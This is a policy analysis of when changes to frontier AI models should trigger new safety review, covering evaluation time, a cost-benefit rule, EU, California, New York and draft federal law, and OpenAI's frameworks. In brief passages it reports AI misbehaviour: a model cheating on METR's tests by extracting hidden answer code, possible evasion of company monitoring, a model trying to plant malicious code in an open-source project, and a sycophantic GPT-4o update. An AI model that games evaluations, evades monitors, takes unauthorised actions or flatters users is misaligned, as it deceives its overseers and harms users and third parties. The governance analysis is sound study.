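The EU code considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most risks and methods. METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, came closest. Developers' own testing may have become shorter too. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, summarising an April 2025 Financial Times report, says OpenAI was giving safety evaluators only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

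The length of a test affects what it can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the testers may end up studying a different version from the one it releases.

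Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic released at least nine models or versions, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once, or about one every six weeks. The gaps can be similar for new models and point releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, the card for Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos arrived around the start of September. An outside team that gave each of the nine releases the EU code's four weeks would spend 36 weeks of the year on Anthropic alone.

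Counting model names misses some changes. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the earlier version in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. This was 41 days after the limited preview announced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions only as "July" and "August", so an approval for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show which one it covered.

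METR has tried reviewing models on a schedule instead of at every release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week window in which METR assessed the risk of misalignment from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Scheduled reviews take far less of the evaluators' time than reviewing every release, but a model finished the day after the window closes has to wait for the next review.

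### A rule for choosing which changes to review

The trade-off can be written as a rule. Review a change when

**p × d × H > C + D**

Here *p* is the chance that the change creates a serious new risk, and *d* is the chance that a review catches the risk and averts the harm. *H* is the size of the harm, *C* is the cost of the review and *D* is the cost of the delay. The left side is the expected harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the total cost of the review. *H*, *C* and *D* have to be in the same unit, such as dollars.

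In an invented example, Larch's developer makes 20 changes a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of creating a serious new risk. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is too high to ignore. But if a full review takes three weeks and one team does the reviews one at a time, reviewing all 20 changes would take 60 weeks, which is more than a year.

Now suppose that a serious shift would cause $500 million of harm, that a review has a 50% chance of averting it, and that each review costs $1 million plus $3 million for the delay. For an average change, the review prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million, of expected harm at a cost of $4 million. Under the rule, the team should review all 20 changes, even though it can't fit them into a year. The rule is applied to each change separately, so it doesn't account for the queue, which makes every later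 change wait longer and raises *D*.

Sorting the changes first gives a better result. Perhaps four of the 20 add powerful tools or involve extensive retraining, and each has an 8% chance of creating a serious risk. The other 16 are routine and have a 0.5% chance each, so the average is still 2%.

| | Each of the 4 larger changes | Each of the 16 routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious new risk | 8% | 0.5% |
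| Expected harm that a full review prevents | $20 million | $1.25 million |
| Cost of review and delay | $4 million | $4 million |
| What the rule recommends | Full review | No full review |

Reviewing only the four larger changes takes 12 weeks and covers 80% of the expected serious shifts. It prevents $80 million of expected harm for $16 million, a net gain of $64 million. Reviewing all 20 would prevent $100 million for $80 million, a net gain of $20 million before counting delays from the queue. The routine changes may still deserve a quick test. A test that cost $200,000, including any delay, and averted a serious harm a quarter of the time would prevent about $625,000 of expected harm per change.

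If the developer sorts changes incorrectly, mistaking a larger change for a routine one and skipping the review loses it $16 million in expected value, while giving a routine change an unnecessary full review wastes $2.75 million. With these numbers, a doubtful change should get a full review if the chance that it is one of the larger ones is more than about one in seven.

Hiring more teams would let reviews overlap, if enough qualified evaluators existed. Fixed waiting periods can also overlap. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor and then wait before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. Training could continue during the wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, but it would apply only to model families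 substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait.

That proposal also sorts changes, using capability as the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside testers may need only the most basic level of access for a minor update, and Microsoft wanted new reports only after major shifts in risk. People on both sides can therefore accept some sorting. They are more likely to disagree about who does it, since a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a change routine.

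### Where the rule fails

The least reliable number in the rule is *p*. With the costs above, a full review is worthwhile when *p* is higher than 1.6%, so estimates of 1% and 2% lead to opposite decisions. It is hard to tell from experience which estimate is right. After 20 changes without a serious problem, *p* could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show from its record alone that *p* was below 1.6%, the developer would need about 186 trouble-free changes in a row, which would take more than nine years. By then it would be changing very different models. Several small changes can also add up to a risk that none of them creates alone.

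No one knows *d* very well either. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but it still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was unlikely to be far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that a traditional test before release can't show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. For that danger, repeating the same kind of review would add to *C* and do little to improve *d*.

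The value of *d* depends on both finding a problem and acting on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of five major updates to that model in about a year. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. It had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

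Delaying a release for review can also cause harm. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, and recorded 17 unauthorised actions. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. These findings were a good reason to test Mythos 5.1 as well. But Ticong also reports that, in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. If those results carry over to real use, a long review would have kept customers on the more dangerous version. annawang allows for a similar problem by letting the auditor authorise one named version early to deal with an emergency.

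Developers and the public may also disagree about *H*. A developer pays for the review and the delay, but other people would suffer much of the harm. If Larch's developer expected to bear only a fifth of the $500 million, reviewing even the four larger changes would at best break even, so it would have no financial reason to review any of them. An outside reviewer or a liability rule could bring the rest of the harm into the calculation.

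The size of the harm also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. If a fault in Larch caused $10 million of harm a day and the developer removed it after four days, it would cause $40 million of harm in total. A full review of even a larger change would then prevent only $1.6 million of expected harm, less than the review cost, and careful monitoring would be the better investment. But quick removal depends on somebody noticing the fault, which is more likely when millions of people can see the model's flattery than when it helps one user with a weapon and that user has every reason to keep quiet.

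When a developer can't undo a release, as when it publishes the weights, the harm may continue for as long as people use the model. At $10 million a day, the harm would reach $500 million in 50 days. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting. A developer that delays can still release the model next month if the tests go well, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. So an irreversible release can justify a full review even when the best estimate of *p* is below the rule's threshold for one.

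## What the law counts as a material change

The legal definition of a change that needs review matters because a developer that classifies its own changes has a reason to call a risky one routine. European and American lawmakers use similar words, such as "substantial" and "material", but attach different consequences to them. In the EU, a material change can require a frontier developer to repeat its whole risk assessment before release. In California, and in New York from January 2027, the developer must publish a new report. None of these laws requires the developer to get government permission before selling the changed model.

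### The triggers in the EU code

The EU's AI Act presumes that models above its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold carry "systemic risk". Their developers can show that they meet the resulting duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, provides for quick checks and full assessments, with separate rules for when each is due.

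Under Measure 1.2, a company that signs the code agrees to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for a full evaluation. The company chooses its own trigger points but has to describe and justify them in its safety framework. The code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while it answers) or affordances (the tools and access that determine what the model is in a position to do).

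Larch's developer might therefore test it every three months, before widening access or connecting a new tool, and whenever the developer doubles the computation allowed per answer. The code doesn't set any of these numbers. If the developer chose a tenfold increase in computation as its trigger, a ninefold increase wouldn't prompt a check, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to argue that the developer chose the trigger badly.

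A worrying result should lead to a broader test or to a full assessment. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier findings that still apply to the model.

The company must complete a full assessment before a model first goes on the EU market. In its Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, it must update the report and repeat the assessment behind it.

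The code gives several examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances may have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. People may have begun to use the model differently or to build it into different products. A serious incident or near miss may have occurred, even with a similar model. Researchers may also have shown that the original tests poorly reflect real use.

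The company also sets some of the grounds for treating a change as material, because each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would stop holding. Larch's developer would have to record, for example, that its conclusion about cyber attacks assumes Larch has no tools and uses a modest amount of computation per answer. Giving Larch a browser would then meet a condition the company wrote down before it had a browser product to sell, which makes it harder to call the change routine.

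Under this test, the size of a change matters less than its effect on the developer's justification for release. If the developer justified releasing Larch by showing that it could not carry out an attack, adding a tool for running code undermines that justification. If the developer had assumed that Larch could attack and had relied on filters and account checks, the same tool might make little difference. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the first report being specific, because a report that called Larch "safe for general use" would provide little to compare a change with.

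The deadline for an update depends on what triggered it. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before offering the changed model in the EU. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

This distinction makes it unclear how to treat tools. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, limits the chapter to models and excludes AI systems, though it also tells companies to consider the software and computing resources that will foreseeably surround a model. The wording leaves room for a company to argue that a browser changes the system around Larch, so adding one isn't a deliberate change "to a model" and the company can launch first and assess afterwards. The stricter reading, which counts the browser as a change to the model, is probably better because Measure 7.6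 mentions additional tools and Samwald and colleagues ask companies to interpret the code in light of its purpose.

A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Microsoft had objected to reports every six months on whether companies were following their frameworks. The final code asks for this review every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate.

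The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days after the company signs it off, but doesn't approve it. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version. A changed model could therefore be on sale for weeks before an official read the full case for it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene afterwards by demanding information, running its own evaluations, ordering a recall and fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

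### One model throughout its life

The US order of June 2026 left open whether an updated model is a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer that question for EU law. A model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and anything the developer later does to it, before or after it goes on sale, is part of the same model. If Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came from a single pre-training run, the Commission would consider them one model. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes the developer's later training as "never a new model".

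The developer still has to review its changes. The Commission expects it to assess systemic risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. For the original developer, then, the EU defines a model very broadly but limits what a past assessment covers. Larch can remain one model for five years and still need a full assessment each time its safety justification fails.

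The broad definition has an odd effect on older models. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this extra time to the model's whole life. A developer could retrain a model released in June 2025 several times during 2026, and each version would appear to keep the later deadline. A competitor that began pre-training a new model in 2026 would have to comply as soon as it released the model.

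The Commission does rule on an individual model in one situation, when a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP tries to show that it nevertheless presents no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The developer must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse it.

The facts on which an exemption rests can concern more than the model's weights. The Commission strongly advises developers seeking an exemption to include anything that may bear on the model's capabilities, such as expected tool use and context length. If a developer won its exemption partly by stating that a model would run without tools, adding tools would change those facts. This is the closest EU law on general-purpose models comes to officially approving a stated configuration, although the Commission is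 approving an exemption. It won't grant an exemption on the basis of good safeguards, since in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

A separate part of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. It includes systems that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Being powerful doesn't make Larch high-risk in this sense, but a recruitment tool built on it would be high-risk.

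Before selling such a tool, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. This check is called a conformity assessment, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new one need not involve an outside assessor.

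Changes that the provider determined in advance are exempt. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that keep learning after they are sold. The provider must have determined the changes and their effect on performance at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The exemption suits regular, limited updates. For example, the recruitment tool's provider could plan to retrain a ranking component every quarter on new job titles, and document the method, the tests and the error rates it will accept. Retraining that follows the plan then needs no new assessment.

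Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for. If Larch's successor comes out a year later, the provider can't have documented its performance in advance. The provider may have planned to change models at some point, but a plan to install whatever comes next gives very little indication of how the tool will perform. Even an unplanned replacement counts as a substantial modification only if it affects the tool's compliance or purpose. The provider therefore has to do some review, by testing the tool, to find out whether the law requires a full one.

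A change of purpose can count as a material change even when the software stays the same. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use. An employer that set up the standard Larch assistant to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. This rule is close to per-deployment authorisation in that it depends on what people use the system for.

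The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone planning around the duties needs the current consolidated text of the Act. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already in use before the start date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a change can trigger a system's first assessment as well as a repeat.

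### California and New York: a new report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It defines other terms, including "property", but not "substantially modified".

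Large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, write their own test for a material change. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The statute requires the developer to comply with its framework and forbids materially false statements about doing so. But the developer can change the test, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

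Smaller frontier developers must also produce a report after a substantial modification, but they don't have to publish a framework. Such a company could train a model above the threshold, modify it several times and never tell the public which changes it considers substantial.

Every frontier developer must give basic facts in the report, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The developer can publish it before or at release, so the state is not guaranteed any time to examine it first. This provision also gives the state no power to reject the report, and a developer that honestly summarised a bad assessment would satisfy the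 duty to publish.

Under SB 53, outsiders can still compare a company's published test with its later releases and complain if the company seems to have broken its own rule. But the duty to publish a new report applies only when a company deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A company could retrain Larch and give it only to its own staff without publishing one. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months.

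New York has adopted nearly the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million.

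The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a model has changed substantially, while California requires only a description. It also doesn't define a substantial change. But it has a section on rulemaking, so New York's new AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, may be able to supply a definition.

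New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the new office and renew it every two years, or earlier if the information in it changes materially. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a material change here has little to do with the model. This provision would require a new filing if the company took on a new major shareholder, but not if Larch became able to break into networks.

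### A federal definition based on deployment

The July draft of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. The developer would have to publish a report before or at the time of the change. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to set more exact criteria.

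The definition covers changes that a test of the weights would miss. It is also partly circular, since a change is substantial if it calls for an assessment, yet developers need the definition to decide whether they must report a change. The wording also fits retraining badly. If Larch's developer trained it further on security data and offered it to the same customers with the same features, the model might become far more dangerous with no obvious change in how the company deployed it. The Commerce Department's criteria could address this, but only within the statutory definition.

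The table applies the EU code and the federal bill to the six changes from Larch's first year. No court or regulator has ruled on such cases, so the answers are interpretations. California and New York have no column because the answer there would depend on the test in the developer's own framework.

| Change to Larch | New full assessment under the EU code? | Substantial modification under the federal bill? |
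|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Only if it upsets the safety justification, for example by lowering refusals | Unlikely |
| A fine-tune on medical records | Yes, if Larch's capabilities or tendencies change materially | Unclear, unless it comes with a new feature |
| Web and code tools | Yes, because the first finding assumed no tools | Probably, as a new feature |
| Ten times more computation per answer | Probably; the code mentions inference compute | Unclear |
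| A filter removed for vetted users | Probably, because the justification relied on the filter | Probably |
| Publication of the weights | Yes, because filters and monitoring no longer apply | Yes, if it calls for a risk assessment; the bill names this change |

The code handles the list better, mainly because it takes into account the reasons for the original decision. The bill is clearer about publishing the weights, which Measure 7.6 doesn't mention. A rule could use both methods, with a short list of changes that always require review and a general test for the rest.

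### When someone else changes the model

When a company modifies another developer's model, the first question under EU law is who is responsible for the result. Article 53 of the AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the Act, a modified model may be a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that modified it becomes its provider.

Under EU product law, a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The European Commission applies this principle to AI by treating whoever modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission also gives an indicative threshold of more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

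Suppose Larch took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. One third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company that uses more than this to change Larch becomes the provider of the changed model. The changed model keeps Larch's classification, so the company must notify the Commission, assess the systemic risks and meet the Act's other requirements for a model of this kind.

The choice of a fraction, instead of a fixed number, follows from how training works. For many large language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

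**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

where *P* is the number of parameters, which include the weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If Larch has 2 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A modifier works with the same parameters, so *P* cancels out, and one third of the compute means one third of the tokens. The rule in effect asks whether the modifier trained Larch on more than about 14 trillion tokens. For a model half the size, the same number of tokens would take half the compute, which is why the Commission thinks a relative threshold treats large and small models equally.

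A modifier often won't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fallback threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

For Larch, the fallback is 50 times lower than the ordinary line. A change that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be only 0.8% of Larch's original training compute, but it would exceed the fallback and make the modifier a provider. If Larch's developer disclosed its training compute, the same change would fall far below the ordinary line. The developer's secrecy adds to its customers' legal duties, and this effect grows with model size because the fallback is fixed while the ordinary line rises with training compute.

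California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use" to train a frontier model. On the most natural reading, a company that modifies Larch is a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others. A company that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for fine-tuning has done more than build an application, though neither statute expressly covers this case.

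The next table compares four possible modifications of Larch. The times assume 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission uses these figures in one of its examples.

| Training by the modifier | Share of Larch's original compute | Time on 1,000 chips | EU provider, if Larch's figure is known | EU provider, if the fallback applies | Frontier developer in California |
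|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (a billion tokens of hospital notes) | 0.0024% | 7 hours | No | No | No |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% | 94 days | No | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 24% | 7.7 years | No | Yes | Probably |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40% | 12.8 years | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A hospital that fine-tunes Larch on its own records is far from meeting any of these thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this is deliberate, since modifiers are supposed to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines say that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describe it as mainly forward-looking. The criterion could matter more if companies begin to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for models they download.

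The one-third threshold is also uncertain, because the Commission accepts a figure for training compute if it is accurate to within 30%. If Larch's developer reports 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁶, and one third of it between about 1.2 and 2.2 × 10²⁶. A modifier that spent 1.5 × 10²⁶ could not be sure whether it had crossed the true threshold.

Sometimes it isn't clear who modified the model. If the hospital fine-tunes Larch through an online service, for example, the weights may never leave the developer's servers. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be important. If the developer counts as having modified Larch, the one-third rule doesn't apply, the fine-tune becomes part of Larch's life cycle, and the developer is responsible for any new risk.

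The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifiers. Suppose one company trains Larch further with 30% of its original compute, and a second company buys the result and adds another 30%. Together they have added 60%, but neither has passed one third. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the second model differs significantly from Larch. The guidelines don't bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

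The one-third rule makes anyone who makes a large enough modification responsible for it, partly because the Commission thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the model's risks. That suggests the developer should foresee the effects of changes below the threshold. The code supports this reading, since it calls for safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. If Larch's weights were public, its developer would have to anticipate every modification that used less than 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could test cheap attacks on the refusals, but it couldn't afford to try even a few of the larger modifications.

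### How later training adds up

Compute also determines whether these laws apply to a model at all, and for this purpose the original developer's later training does count. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" toward that total.

Suppose Larch's developer also has a smaller model, Alder, which took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train. A round of reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, which brings the total to 9.5 × 10²⁵ and leaves Alder outside the statute. A later fine-tune adds 0.7 × 10²⁵, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and makes Alder a frontier model under the law, even though this step was the smallest of the three and may have been the least important for safety.

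Further training doesn't affect coverage for Larch, which began at 5 × 10²⁶. Its total compute doesn't establish whether a new version is "substantially modified" either. A developer might choose to use compute to decide that in its own framework, but the statutes don't require this.

The EU adds up compute in a similar way for its 10²⁵ threshold. A developer whose model starts below the threshold must track the total throughout the model's life and notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission asks developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and uses only the best 10, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and computation that helped only by teaching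 its engineers something.

### What compute measures, and what it misses

Compute works reasonably well as a legal test for picking out the few models that deserve close attention. Developers have to plan and pay for compute in advance, so they can usually tell before a training run begins whether the law will apply. Two engineers with the same records should calculate similar totals, while two teams could easily disagree about how dangerous a model has become. Compute also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from, which have a lot to do with how capable a newly pre-trained model is.

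Training compute works much less well as a test for changes. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of hospital notes takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the same as fine-tuning on a billion tokens of instructions for breaking into hospital networks. Removing a model's refusals can take far less training than either. The EU's threshold for Larch is about 14,000 times the compute used for the hospital fine-tune, so many dangerous changes would fall below it.

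A large change may also be harmless. A company could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Larch to work well in dozens of neglected languages and leave its dangerous capabilities much as they were. The company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though its modification might well have added less risk than a weekend spent weakening the model's refusals.

Some gains in capability add little to the compute total. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another, usually stronger one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private examples for the student model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Better training methods also produce more capability from the same number of operations. As methods improve, more capable models will therefore fall below a threshold set in 2025, unless someone lowers it.

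Changes outside training don't count, so of the six changes to Larch only the medical fine-tune would count, and it would add 0.0024%. The EU's rules for original developers avoid this problem because Measure 7.6 covers capabilities, tools and use. The rule for downstream modifiers doesn't avoid it, although the Commission could apply its broad underlying test of a "significant change" to catch a small but dangerous fine-tune.

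The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will look for other criteria that are fairly easy to assess. California is also reviewing its definition of a frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's first recommendations on whether to update the definition are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model falls under the definition, and whether developers could tell before they start training. Both considerations favour compute over capability tests. The review covers who and what the statute regulates, so the department need not address the statute's lack of a definition for "substantially modified".

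## How AI companies decide when to test again

EU, California and New York law all let developers define part of what counts as a material change, which they do in their safety frameworks. METR lists a timetable for evaluations among the elements these frameworks share, although each company has its own approach. Some early versions set the interval between tests as a number of months or a multiple of computing power. Under the current OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, the decision to test again mostly depends on whether a model has become "significantly" more capable or its risks have "materially" changed, and the developer makes that judgment.

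### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI works from two overlapping documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California and EU law. When OpenAI (2026) announced it that May, it called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An update could therefore matter under one document but not the other.

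Under Section 4 of the newer framework, OpenAI will update the Model Report for a model covered by EU law when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. It will complete a new risk assessment before updating the report. The framework's examples of what could prompt an update are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

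Most of this follows the EU code, but OpenAI's example about integrations is narrower. Under the code, a material change in use or integration can be reason enough to reassess. In OpenAI's example, the change must already have materially increased the risk, even though the assessment is meant to determine whether it has.

Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes the same three exceptions as the code but words one of them more loosely. That exception lets a company skip an update if the model hasn't changed. The code requires the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances all to be unchanged, but OpenAI mentions only capabilities. The GPT-4o update that flattered users changed the model's tendencies, so OpenAI could have skipped a new report on it under its own wording. That wording comes from what OpenAI calls a public summary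 of its framework for the EU, so the full text may be stricter, and the code applies to the company either way.

The exception for a model whose more capable successor is due within a month could apply often. If a company released a more capable model every six weeks, a check on a random date would fall within 30 days of the next release about 70% of the time. The new model would get its own report. But the older one might no longer be among the company's most capable models, and the six-monthly check might never cover it, even if customers kept using it for another year.

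OpenAI also provides for lighter tests, which it "may from time to time" run at trigger points. These may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. For example, when OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August, this wording allowed a lighter test but didn't require one. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much retraining or extra computation would prompt a test.

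The document is also OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, but it doesn't use the statute's phrase "substantially modified". Its main rule for updating a report applies only to models that EU law covers, so Californians have to infer what counts as a substantial modification from the six-monthly check and the optional light evaluations.

### The scope of the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework has a clearer rule. It covers new and updated deployments alike if there is a "plausible" chance that they will reach a dangerous level of capability and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that level. A Safeguards Report describes the ways a deployment could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards prevent each one.

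OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the rule covers: every frontier model it plans to release externally; any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its staff use; a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions; and an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A change in deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features, counts when it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The draft federal FRONTIER Act gives almost the same three examples of changed conditions, 15 months after OpenAI published them.

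This rule would work well for most of Larch's changes, since publishing the weights, removing a filter, and adding web and code tools would each mean that part of the earlier reports no longer applied.

The rule works less well for retraining. In a footnote, OpenAI says that if a model has not reached the "High" capability level, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises (stores with less precise weights, so that the model costs less to run) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The exception is if OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Engineers might notice such an increase in the coding and mathematics scores they collect for every product, but those scores would be much less likely to reveal that fine-tuning had made a model better at helping someone grow a pathogen.

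Once models have reached "High", OpenAI may already have a Safeguards Report that addresses the risks at that level, so a literal reader could conclude that the rule doesn't cover later models until they might reach "Critical". However, the example of every frontier model for external release suggests that the rule does cover them. When the answer is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, though the board can reverse those decisions.

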